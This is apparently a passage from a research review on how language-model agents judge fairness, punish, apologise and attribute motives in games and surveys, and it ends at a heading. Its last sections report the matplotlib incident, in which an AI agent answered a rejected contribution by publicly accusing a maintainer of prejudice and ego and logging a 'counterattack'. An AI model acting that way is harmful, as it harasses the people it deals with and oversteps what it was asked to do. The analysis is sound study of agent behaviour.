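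A partner may also look selfish because it has a different idea of what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players, Ana and Ben, each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, Ana gets 4 points and Ben gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the higher total and Stravinsky the more equal result, so someone could defend either choice without favouring one player.

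Suppose Ana aims for the highest total and Ben for equality. When Ben insists on Stravinsky, he seems to be gaining 1 point by making her lose 2, so Ana would infer that his λ is below ½. The Bayesian Reciprocator could also mistake a preference for equality for too little concern for others. Two Reciprocators who fully trust each other maximise their total payoff, so a partner who prefers equality, however sincerely, has a different utility function and loses their concern.

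Stastny and colleagues found this problem in trained agents, using versions of Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat with different standards of fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coins game, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In games where the standards conflicted, agents did much worse together when their standards differed than when they shared one.

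In one of these games, the players could collect some coins only by moving onto them together. This gave the highest total reward but benefited one player more. The other player could sometimes collect a coin alone. An agent that cared about equality treated taking a coin alone as fair compensation, while an agent that cared only about the total reward punished it as defection.

The proposed remedy is to give the agent a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing its partner, the agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another standard on the list. If it does, the agent picks a standard again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no standard on the list. Coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common.

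A flexible agent is easier to exploit because it follows the standard of a partner who refuses to change. If Ana accepts both standards and Ben accepts only equality, she gets 2 points every time, which is better than nothing. But a selfish Ben could get the same result by pretending to care about equality. Ana can tell whether he is sincere by watching what he does when equality would earn him less. If the payoffs for Bach were reversed, so that he got 4 and she got 1, a sincere Ben would still choose Stravinsky, while a selfish one would switch to Bach.

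Until such a game comes up, Ana has reason to avoid an all-or-nothing response. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) proposes "gradual tit-for-tat", in which an agent estimates how cooperative its partner is and roughly matches that level. Partial cooperation limits what Ben can take if he is selfish. If he is sincere, it preserves most of the benefit of working together and gives Ana more of his choices to learn from.

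Cooperation can still decline when both partners match each other's contributions. If Ana and Ben each see the other's contribution as 10 per cent smaller than intended and return what they think they received, cooperation falls to about a third of its original level after ten exchanges. To prevent this, each would have to return slightly more than they think they received, which a selfish partner could again exploit.

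## Language-model agents after unfair treatment: punishment and apology

Most of the agents described so far learned or calculated their responses by playing one kind of game many times. A language model usually has no such practice. It reads the rules and the history of the game, then writes its next move. Because it works in words, researchers can also let it do things the other agents could not, such as apologise.

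### Paying to punish an unfair split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,017 people and 4,068 language-model agents punish someone who has treated a third person unfairly. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each played 1,017 times, and each time the model's instructions included the age, gender and personality scores of one of the human participants.

In each of 60 rounds, two players had earned 30 points together and one of them proposed a split, ranging from 15/15 to 20/10 in the proposer's favour. The observer had 10 points and could pay between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero. Observers also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, before and after deciding.

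People punished more when the split was less equal, and less when punishing cost more. The models mostly accepted 15/15, but their rate of punishment jumped at 16/14 and stayed high up to 20/10. Cost affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the cost was higher. Overall, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

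The models seem to have followed a rule against unequal proposals. A dislike of unequal payoffs, like the one Hughes and colleagues gave their agents, does not explain this pattern. Punishing a 16/14 split leaves the two players with 0 and 14 points, which widens the gap between them from 2 points to 14, and punishing a 20/10 split leaves the gap at 10. Envy of the proposer does not explain it either, because the proposer is 5 points ahead of the observer after an equal split and only 6 ahead after a 16/14 split. The experiment cannot show whether the models would have applied the same rule to a split chosen by a coin, because the proposer always appeared to have chosen the split.

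The models tended to punish more when they reported less pleasant feelings. For unequal splits, the correlation between reported pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people. When Liu and colleagues ran the game without asking about feelings, both people and models punished less. The difference was larger for three of the four models than for people.

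Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. But a model may also take a question about its feelings as a sign that the situation calls for outrage, then choose a punishment to match its answer. Either way, asking an agent how it feels can make it harsher without giving it any new information about the person it is judging.

### How reasoning affects punishment

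Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared them with ordinary models from the same four companies, running each game 100 times. As an observer, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 punished in 59 trials, while its ordinary model GPT-4o punished in 98. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its ordinary one, but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished more.

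When the model itself was the victim, the effect of reasoning on punishment depended on the game. In one game, the model could pay to punish a partner who had failed to cooperate with it, and all four reasoning models did so less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. In the ultimatum game, OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models again punished less, but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished more. GPT-4o punished its own uncooperative partners in only 13 trials, so a model's readiness to punish on someone else's behalf may not reliably predict how it responds when it is shortchanged itself.

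A model can punish less without being more forgiving. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, o1 cooperated in 16 of 100 trials, compared with 95 for GPT-4o. It was less willing to give up any of its own payoff without a direct benefit, whether to cooperate or to punish. In a ten-round game in which agents contributed to a common fund, groups of four GPT-4o agents kept cooperating at a very high rate. In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents, the GPT-4o agents contributed less and less, and the group's cooperation fell below 50 per cent.

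### Apologising for an imposed defection

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Each of their 8,640 records involves two copies of the same model in a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of points. In the standard version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10.

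The experimenters decided the result of the first round without having the agents play it, then told each agent what it and its partner had chosen. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and selected a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. After reading each other's answers, both agents chose their next move, which ended the record. In 7,680 of the records, the agents also read about an earlier round and who had apologised after it.

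GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had supposedly defected, and rarely otherwise. Claude distinguished less sharply between its own defections and its partner's. Its apologies also seemed to depend on whether its partner had apologised before. After its own one-sided defection, it apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23 per cent of the time if it alone had. Mistral apologised almost every time its partner had exploited it, even though it had nothing to apologise for.

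The table shows how often agents cooperated in the next round after the first agent had defected and apologised.

| Model | After one-sided defection: apologiser | After one-sided defection: exploited partner | After mutual defection: apologiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% |

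The exploited partner's figure measures forgiveness, and it does not track how reliably the apologiser cooperates afterwards. Gemini agents almost always cooperated after apologising, yet more than half of the exploited Gemini agents defected. Both were copies of the same model, so the exploited agent could in principle have predicted the apologiser's move by working out what it would do in that position.

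### Adding compensation

In another 480 records, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty. After a one-sided defection in the standard game, for example, a transfer of 5 would change the penalties from 0 and 10 to 5 each. No agent transferred anything after a round in which it had cooperated. For each model, the table covers the 30 records in which the first agent had exploited its partner.

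| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average transfer | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Gemini provides the most informative comparison because it often apologised without paying compensation. It cooperated on its next move in all 30 records, so whether it had paid did not help predict what it would do. Its partners cooperated in all 8 records with compensation but in only 4 of the 22 without. They may have been responding to the payment or to a difference in the messages, since the agents chose whether to pay and what to write.

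Claude showed the opposite pattern. Both agents cooperated after 9 of its 16 apologies without compensation, but after only 3 of its 14 apologies with compensation.

Economists usually expect costly apologies to be more believable than free ones, because someone who plans to defect again has less reason to pay. That argument is weaker here because the transfer changed the penalties that the agents read about but affected no later payoff, and the record ended one move later. Mistral also offered an average of 2 points after every mutual defection. If both copies offer the same amount, the transfers cancel out and neither copy loses any points.

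### What a partner can learn from an apology

An apology is uninformative if an agent gives one after every defection, regardless of what it plans to do next. The same is true of a human player's claim to have meant well.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually cooperate after apologising for a defection, but they apologise for nearly all their defections, so a partner learns more from knowing which model it faces than from the apology. After a one-sided defection, Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 41 per cent if it had not, so the odds of cooperation were about four times as high with an apology. Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it had apologised after mutual defection. It cooperated 49 per cent of the time after apologising and 94 per cent after not apologising, so the odds were about one-sixteenth as high with an apology.

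Even if an apology reliably predicted cooperation, it would not show why the agent had defected. An exploiter can apologise and then cooperate because cooperation has become more profitable, and an agent that defected by mistake can apologise sincerely and then defect again because it expects retaliation. Ufeoshi and colleagues could not test whether apologies were truthful about the past, because their agents had made no real past decision. The instructions always described the first-round moves as choices, so none of the apologies followed a mistake.

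Some broken promises may have been misunderstandings. The instructions neutrally called defecting Option A and cooperating Option B, and Claude sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A. When compensation was available, exploited Mistral agents always recommended that both agents choose Option A and then chose it themselves, while their partners chose Option B in 21 of 30 records. The recommendation could have been a mistake about the payoffs or an attempt to benefit from them.

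### Betrayal and recovery over several rounds

When they cannot exchange messages, several recent models rarely cooperate after a partner defects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6 and 0.3 per cent. These averages cover many games, but they suggest that cooperation could be fragile. By the formula used earlier for generous tit-for-tat, two players who always followed Claude's rates would eventually cooperate in only about 38 per cent of rounds, even if neither ever made a move by mistake.

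A model can also provoke a partner's defections and then misinterpret them. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a small reasoning model play 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each against five fixed strategies. The model had access to only the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each strategy.

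Against tit-for-tat, the model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. As mutual defections accumulated, it more often concluded that its partner always defected. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying its partner's strategy, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning. More reasoning reduced the probability of the best move from 0.71 to 0.35.

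The mistake is partly understandable. If both players have defected for ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player's visible record is the same as a constant defector's. Cooperating would reveal which strategy the partner is using. The instructions gave each round a 70 per cent chance of leading to another, so cooperating for two rounds as a test raises the model's expected score if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above about 32 per cent.

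*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which cooperation recovered. Two agents running Google's Gemini Pro chose how much to produce, and each earned 15 points minus their combined output for every unit it produced. Both had settled on the cooperative quantity of 3.75. In round 6, the experimenters set the partner's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable way to exploit the agent. The agent responded with 5. The most profitable reply would have been about 4.69, so producing 5 reduced the agent's earnings by roughly 0.1 points and its partner's by about 1.8. In round 7, the experimenters cut the partner's quantity to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75.

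Yao and colleagues call this cut an apology, but it contained no words and, compared with cooperating, left the partner 6.25 points worse off and the agent about 4.7 points better off. They illustrate only one such run. In a related game, they instructed agents to punish exploitation and match cooperation, so the prompt may partly explain similar behaviour here. The experimenters also controlled both of the partner's moves, so the agent treated a forced "betrayal" as a choice.

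An agent can also protect itself without retaliating. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested this in a game where four teammates needed a correct four-part password to escape. Three ran the same model, and the fourth followed a script that sometimes gave a wrong answer. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part of the password. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game when it had no memory of earlier games, 1.3 when the scripted teammate was always reliable, and 2.1 in the reliable games that followed a single error at the start.

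GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the teammate that had erred. The two larger Claude models continued to spread their checks across the team, including teammates that had made no mistakes.

Two errors close together damaged trust more than two errors far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57 per cent of its checks at the scripted teammate after errors in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent after errors in games 1 and 5. One can learn nothing about the teammate from the spacing of errors if they are independent slips at a fixed rate, but a cluster is a sign of a lasting fault if that is what causes them. Chen never told the models which was the case, so they may have overreacted or made a reasonable guess.

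### An experiment that varies the cause

None of these experiments held the payoff fixed while varying whether the model was told that its partner chose the low payoff, had no alternative, drew it at random or made a mistake. No published study of language models in games appears to have done this. Related studies cover parts of the problem. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to judge stories in which harm was either a means to a goal or a side effect. The models' judgements of intention correlated with people's, but the models were observers with nothing at stake. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) added execution errors to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This tests whether strategies still work when errors occur, but not how a model responds when it knows that a move was a mistake.

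A game from *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) could be adapted to fill the gap. Two agents each receive $25 from a shared pool, but the partner takes another $15. The model can then pay $5 to make the partner lose $15. An experimenter could keep these amounts and change only the explanation:

| Cause | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Chosen | The partner could take $15 or nothing, and took $15. |
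| Forced | The rules required the partner to take $15. |
| Random | A computer drew the amount. |
| Slip | The partner chose to take nothing, but an error gave it $15. |

A model that follows an outcome-based rule would punish equally often in all four conditions. A fifth condition, in which the partner tries to take $15 and an error prevents it, would show whether the model punishes bad intent when it has lost nothing.

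Experimenters should vary the price of punishment, because several models in Li and Shirado's experiments punished in 95 or more trials out of 100, and rates that high could hide a real effect of intent. About 100 runs per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between punishment rates of 60 and 40 per cent. These runs should use many wordings, because repeating one prompt tests only that prompt. Experimenters should ask about feelings or motives after the decision, since Liu and colleagues found that asking earlier increases punishment.

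The word "error" alone might make a model more lenient. To test this, some prompts could mention an error that affected a different pair of players. If the model becomes equally lenient, it is reacting to the word and not to the cause of its own loss.

The model should also be able to choose whether to stay with the partner or leave, because people gave more weight to intentions in that decision than when they punished. Finally, to test whether the model discounts unreliable claims, the explanation could come from either the experimenter or the partner, whose claims would be false at a known rate.

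## Language models reading the motives behind deliberate acts

An agent that knows its partner acted deliberately still needs to know why. Ben may have left Ana's report unread because of the audit rule or because he wanted a free afternoon, and only the second reason suggests that he will keep exploiting her. In two cases from 2026, language models read such motives in opposite ways. In a survey, models saw less malice in a stranger's act than people did. In a dispute over computer code, an AI agent accused a volunteer of ego and prejudice after he gave an ordinary reason for rejecting its work.

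### Four possible motives for reporting a fraud

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, took their scenario from a survey of people by Brotzeller and colleagues. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services that Schmitt never provided. Depending on the version, Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents imagine working at the same clinic and rate twelve statements about Bauer's reasons, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). There are three statements for each of four motives:

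- Duty: Bauer wanted to do the right thing.
- Concern for others: Bauer wanted to help or support people.
- Self-interest: Bauer wanted to gain an advantage.
- Intent to harm: Bauer wanted to harm or humiliate others, or make them look bad.

Wu and Shi call the first two motives benevolent and the last two malevolent. They compared ratings from 867 people with ratings from Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight Google model that simulated 200 respondents for each version of the story.

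When Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It rated intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower in all four versions. It rated duty 0.60 points higher than people did when he went to the authorities and 1.36 points higher when he went to the newspaper, but about the same when he went to the compliance office. Four Claude models and five models from an earlier study also rated both malevolent motives lower than people did whenever Bauer reported the fraud.

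These gaps may not be errors, because Bauer is fictional, the story gives no true motive, and people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. Gemma and people still both gave their highest ratings for intent to harm when Bauer went to the newspaper.

When Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him less favourably than people did, scoring his sense of duty 0.37 points lower and his concern for others 0.85 points lower.

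### Comparing what a model represents with what it reports

The model may give malice a low rating because it hardly represents a malevolent motive. It may also represent one but leave it out of its answer, perhaps because training discouraged it from speaking ill of someone who reports fraud. Wu and Shi used linear probes to distinguish between these explanations.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

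score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here each z is an activation, each w is its weight and b is a constant. To find the weights, Wu and Shi described each of 70 everyday events in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating the person's motive. They then fitted one probe per motive to score texts stating that motive high and other texts low.

They applied the probe just before Gemma gave its rating. At the same point, they recorded the probability Gemma assigned to each digit from 1 to 6, and used the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities, as its rating. For example, if Gemma gave 70 per cent to 1, 20 per cent to 2 and 10 per cent to 3, its rating was 1.4.

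Probe scores and ratings have different units, so Wu and Shi converted both to a common scale:

position = (reading − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the motive − average for the opposite motive)

A position of 1 means that a rating equals the average for texts that state the motive outright, and 0 means that it equals the average for texts that state the opposite motive. The opposing pairs are duty and intent to harm, and concern for others and self-interest. For example, if ratings for intent to harm averaged 1.2 for the duty texts and 3.7 for the harm texts, a rating of 1.4 would have a position of (1.4 − 1.2)/(3.7 − 1.2) = 0.08.

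| Motive | Compliance office: probe | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For the malevolent motives, Gemma's ratings and the probe readings are close, and both are near zero. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma gave low ratings because it represented little malice, not because it suppressed the malice it represented. For the benevolent motives, the ratings are well above the probe readings, so Gemma reported more virtue than it represented. It rated Bauer's duty in the original story above the level of texts that state duty as the motive.

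The probe for intent to harm can detect malice when the story contains it. The probe reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 after a sentence saying that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt. A sentence that only gave Bauer a reason to resent Schmitt raised the probe reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

Some suppression remains possible, because the evidence against it is less complete than the evidence for exaggerated virtue. The probe readings for intent to harm were 0.12 and 0.15 above the ratings, a difference in the direction suppression would produce. The statistical intervals include zero, but both estimates lie at the edge of their intervals. A gap of 0.15 would equal roughly 0.35 to 0.4 points on the six-point scale, while Gemma's ratings of this motive were on average 0.7 points below people's.

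The probe for self-interest also missed information that Gemma evidently used. When Wu and Shi added that Bauer and Schmitt were rivals for a position, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 on the common scale, but the probe reading rose by only 0.03. Wu and Shi acknowledge that a reading near zero means only that there is no signal of the kind the probe measures. They could also examine the internals of only one model, so the other nine may give similar ratings for different reasons.

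A further experiment shifted Gemma's activations towards those for texts stating a malevolent motive. A shift of 0.88 times the difference between the activations for the harm and duty texts raised the ratings of intent to harm to the human average. It also raised the self-interest ratings almost to the human level, but it further raised the ratings of concern for others, which were already too high. Shifting activations away from duty hardly changed the duty rating until the shift reached 0.8 of the full difference, when the rating dropped steeply. A designer could use such shifts to make a model more suspicious in general, but no single shift reproduced the human ratings of all four motives.

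### Malice that the model does not volunteer

A rating scale for malice suggests the idea to the respondent. To test whether malice would appear in Gemma's answers without that suggestion, Wu and Shi used another of Brotzeller's stories, in which an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In the original survey, 201 people explained in their own words why Stephan reported this or kept quiet. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story.

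Across the four versions, 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0 to 1 per cent of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair left it at 0 to 7 per cent, so the grudge itself caused most of the increase.

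Gemma could therefore attribute malice but rarely did so without an explicit reason. It most often explained reporting the problem within the company as concern for others, which appeared in 87 per cent of its completions and 49 per cent of people's answers. When Stephan reported internally or to the regulator, people mentioned duty about twice as often as Gemma did, although Gemma had rated duty so highly in the other story. The motives Gemma attributes to a person thus depend partly on how the researcher asks. Another language model sorted all the answers into categories without being told who had written them, and its results for the human answers correlated strongly with the original researchers'.

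### What charity could cost an exploited agent

Wu and Shi did not test cooperation. Gemma had no partner, payoff or next move, and Bauer's act did not harm it, so applying the findings to an agent facing exploitation is conjecture.

An agent that rarely suspects malice may take longer than a person to recognise exploitation. Suppose the agent initially thinks exploitation is 1 per cent likely and the person thinks it is 12 per cent likely, roughly the shares of their free-text answers that mentioned malice. These numbers are only an illustration, because how often someone mentions an explanation is not the same as how probable they think it is. If each unhelpful act is twice as likely to come from an exploiter as from an honest partner, the person will consider exploitation more likely than not after three such acts, and the agent after seven. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates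 with a constant defector for those four extra rounds loses 4 points compared with defecting, and the defector gains 16.

But an exploiter like Ben acts from self-interest rather than a wish to harm, and Gemma readily identified self-interest when an act looked selfish. When Stephan kept quiet, all of Gemma's completions mentioned self-interest, compared with 81 per cent of people's answers. A model like this might quickly identify an ordinary free rider but miss one whose behaviour looks worthy. If Ben says he skipped Ana's report to help a struggling trainee, a charitable agent may give him credit that his record does not support.

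Overstating a partner's good intentions could cause a separate problem for agents that keep written notes. An agent might represent only weak evidence that its partner meant well, write that the partner was trying to help, and later treat its own note as fact. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

The two biases also need different remedies. Wu and Shi suggest that a designer could correct exaggerated reports by calibrating the model's answers against human data. Calibration would not help with malice the model barely represents, and instructing the model to mention bad motives more often could produce accusations without making it better at telling who deserves them. The grudge experiment suggests that giving the model relevant history could help. An exploiter won't state its motive, but a record of when the partner helped and when it did not might serve the same purpose as the added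 sentence.

### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun made the opposite kind of attribution. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, and kept a public blog. The case involved Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, whose volunteer maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent's posts, the public discussion thread and the posts of Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, provide a fairly detailed record.

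The dispute concerned a small speed improvement. In *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), dated 10 February, the agent described replacing all 52 uses of a function across 20 files, after which the project's automated checks failed almost immediately. The agent calmly blamed its own "blind replacement". It then limited the change to three files and measured a 36 per cent speed-up.

Shambaugh closed the contribution with a short comment. He wrote that the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and that, according to an earlier discussion, "this issue is intended for human contributors".

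DeepakNess recounts in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* that the agent replied in the same thread about 30 minutes later with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote. "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The post compared Shambaugh's performance improvements with the rejected one and called him insecure and egoistic.

The agent also published a log of the dispute, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Under the heading "Counterattack", it listed writing a "scathing" post and making it a permanent public record. It concluded, among other things, that "research is weaponizable" and that it should fight back. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responds or "doubles down", and to consider appealing to the other maintainers.

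The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, then urged the agent in the thread to behave and to try to understand the project's policy on generative AI. Shambaugh told it that a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed contribution, but offered to "extend you grace". The agent then apologised, acknowledged that it had broken the project's code of conduct, and promised to read project policies and keep its comments to the work.

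The Register dates the closure to Tuesday 10 February and the apology to the next day. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, puts both a day later, which time zones may explain.

A post dated 12 February, *Navigating Open Source as an AI Assistant* (Rathbun, 2026), is milder. The agent still wrote that a few contributors were "outright hostile", but it also mentioned helpful reviews and said it had learned to live with being unwelcome.

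### The stated reason and the motive the agent supplied

Shambaugh's stated reason was that the contributor was an AI agent and the project had set the task aside for people. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts, he explains that he had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than making the change would have taken. He wanted to give new programmers an easy way into the project, and he considers that effort wasted on an AI agent. Matplotlib also has a general policy of requiring a person in the loop for new code, to limit the work for its volunteers.

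In its post, the agent mentioned the explanation about people learning and rejected it: "This isn't about quality. This isn't about learning. This is about control." It was right that Shambaugh had judged the contribution by who submitted it, since he had said so openly. One can also object to the rule without knowing anything about his character. But the agent had no direct evidence for the ego, insecurity and fear of competition that it also attributed to him.

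The agent's main argument was that Shambaugh did the same kind of work himself, and it had found at least seven of his performance improvements in the project. A maintainer guarding a personal specialty would have such a record, but so would one who enjoys this work and follows the project's rules. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations does not change their relative probability, however much of it the agent collects.

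Other evidence favoured the stated reason. Willison notes in *12th February 2026* that the task was labelled "Good first issue", so Shambaugh had not invented its educational purpose to justify the closure. The label alone may have been ambiguous, because this was the agent's first contribution to matplotlib and it could have counted itself as a newcomer. But the closing comment referred to the discussion that reserved the task for people, and the agent quoted the comment in its log without that reference.

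The agent could have tested its suspicion with a case in which the two motives lead to different decisions. For example, a contribution with a person in charge, on a task not reserved for beginners, would have satisfied both of the project's rules. If Shambaugh had closed that too without a technical reason, prejudice would have become a more likely explanation.

The agent also lost very little from the closure. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. Since they decided this afterwards, it cannot have been the reason for the closure.

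Many human readers accepted the motives the agent attributed to Shambaugh. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full thread. His estimate is informal, but it suggests that people also attribute hostile motives to others when they have read only one party's version.

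### What the operator had told the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length, the operator said they had set the agent up to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the changes and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. (Read literally, one line is an admission that the operator told the agent how to respond, but a "not" is probably missing.) After the agent mentioned negative feedback, the operator told it to act more professionally.

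The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction to have strong opinions. Another passage was more relevant to the dispute: "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and its "only real rule" included "Don't be an asshole".

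The agent could edit this file, and the operator could not say when the instruction not to stand down was added. It is unclear whether the operator wrote all of the agent's combative personality or the agent wrote part of it.

It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh, who was the target of the post, estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an AI. These figures are one person's judgement. Shambaugh's evidence that it acted alone is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. But the operator could have sent instructions at any time, remains anonymous and has released no private logs.

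The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh "if" the "experiment" had harmed him. Neither the operator nor Shambaugh could confidently explain why the agent had responded as it did.

### Why one incident gives no rate

To estimate how often AI agents attribute hostile motives, we would need to know how many had contributions rejected and how many of those responded with an accusation. The matplotlib incident is a single accusation, so we can't estimate a rate from it. It became known because it was unusual, while agents that accept a rejection and move on attract no attention.

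One attack in 100 randomly selected refusals would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5 per cent. The matplotlib case was not randomly selected, so even this wide range does not apply to it.

Limited evidence suggests that such attacks were uncommon at the time. Shambaugh reports no other attacks by the same agent, which went on submitting code to other projects. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl software project, told The Register that the senders of AI-written bug reports almost always argue when he questions them, but that he could not recall a personal attack. Stenberg believed that most of those senders were people passing on AI text, so his experience is weak evidence about agents acting alone.

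No one can attribute the incident to a particular model, either. The operator switched between models from several companies, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the underlying model as unknown.

### Charitable in a survey, hostile in a dispute

Several differences between the two cases could explain the opposite attributions. No study has varied these differences in a single model, so the explanations are conjecture, though Wu and Shi's results are relevant to some of them.

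The matplotlib agent may have run on a model unusually prone to infer malice. All ten models that Wu and Shi discuss rated malice below the human level when Bauer reported the fraud, which makes this less likely.

The acts also differed, since reporting a fraud looks admirable and closing someone's contribution looks unfriendly, at least to the contributor. Gemma rated Bauer more generously than people did when he reported the fraud, but rated his duty and concern for others less generously than people did when he kept quiet. If models exaggerate the first impression an act gives, that tendency could make them charitable towards Bauer and hostile towards Shambaugh.

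The agent's instructions may have supplied a hostile explanation. In Wu and Shi's experiment, adding one sentence about a grudge made malice the usual explanation instead of a rare one. A file that warns an agent about bullies could have a similar effect, but the grudge was information about Stephan, whereas the file contained no information about Shambaugh. Instructions that make an agent more suspicious of everyone don't make it better at recognising the people who mean harm.

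The agent was also a party to the dispute, while the surveyed models were bystanders. Being the injured party does not always make a model harsher, since Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o punished far more often on a third person's behalf than on its own. But a party may gain something by making an accusation. Shambaugh thinks the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code. If so, the agent may have attributed to him the motive that would put the most pressure on him, whether or not it considered that motive the most likely.

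Wu and Shi's distinction between representing and reporting a motive also applies here, because the agent's post shows only what it reported. Nobody measured its activations, so it may have represented Shambaugh as prejudiced, or it may have represented him as following an ordinary rule and written a grievance because that fit its instructions and the style of online disputes. Gemma's inflated ratings for duty show that a model can report a motive more strongly than it represents it.

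An experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving one open model the closed contribution as a story. The researchers would vary whether the model is the contributor or a bystander and whether its instructions include the warning about bullies, then compare its written explanation with probe readings for each motive. If the warning changed only the written explanation, the hostility would be in how the model reports the motive. If the probe readings changed too, the warning would have changed how the model represents the maintainer.

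### When to act on an attributed motive

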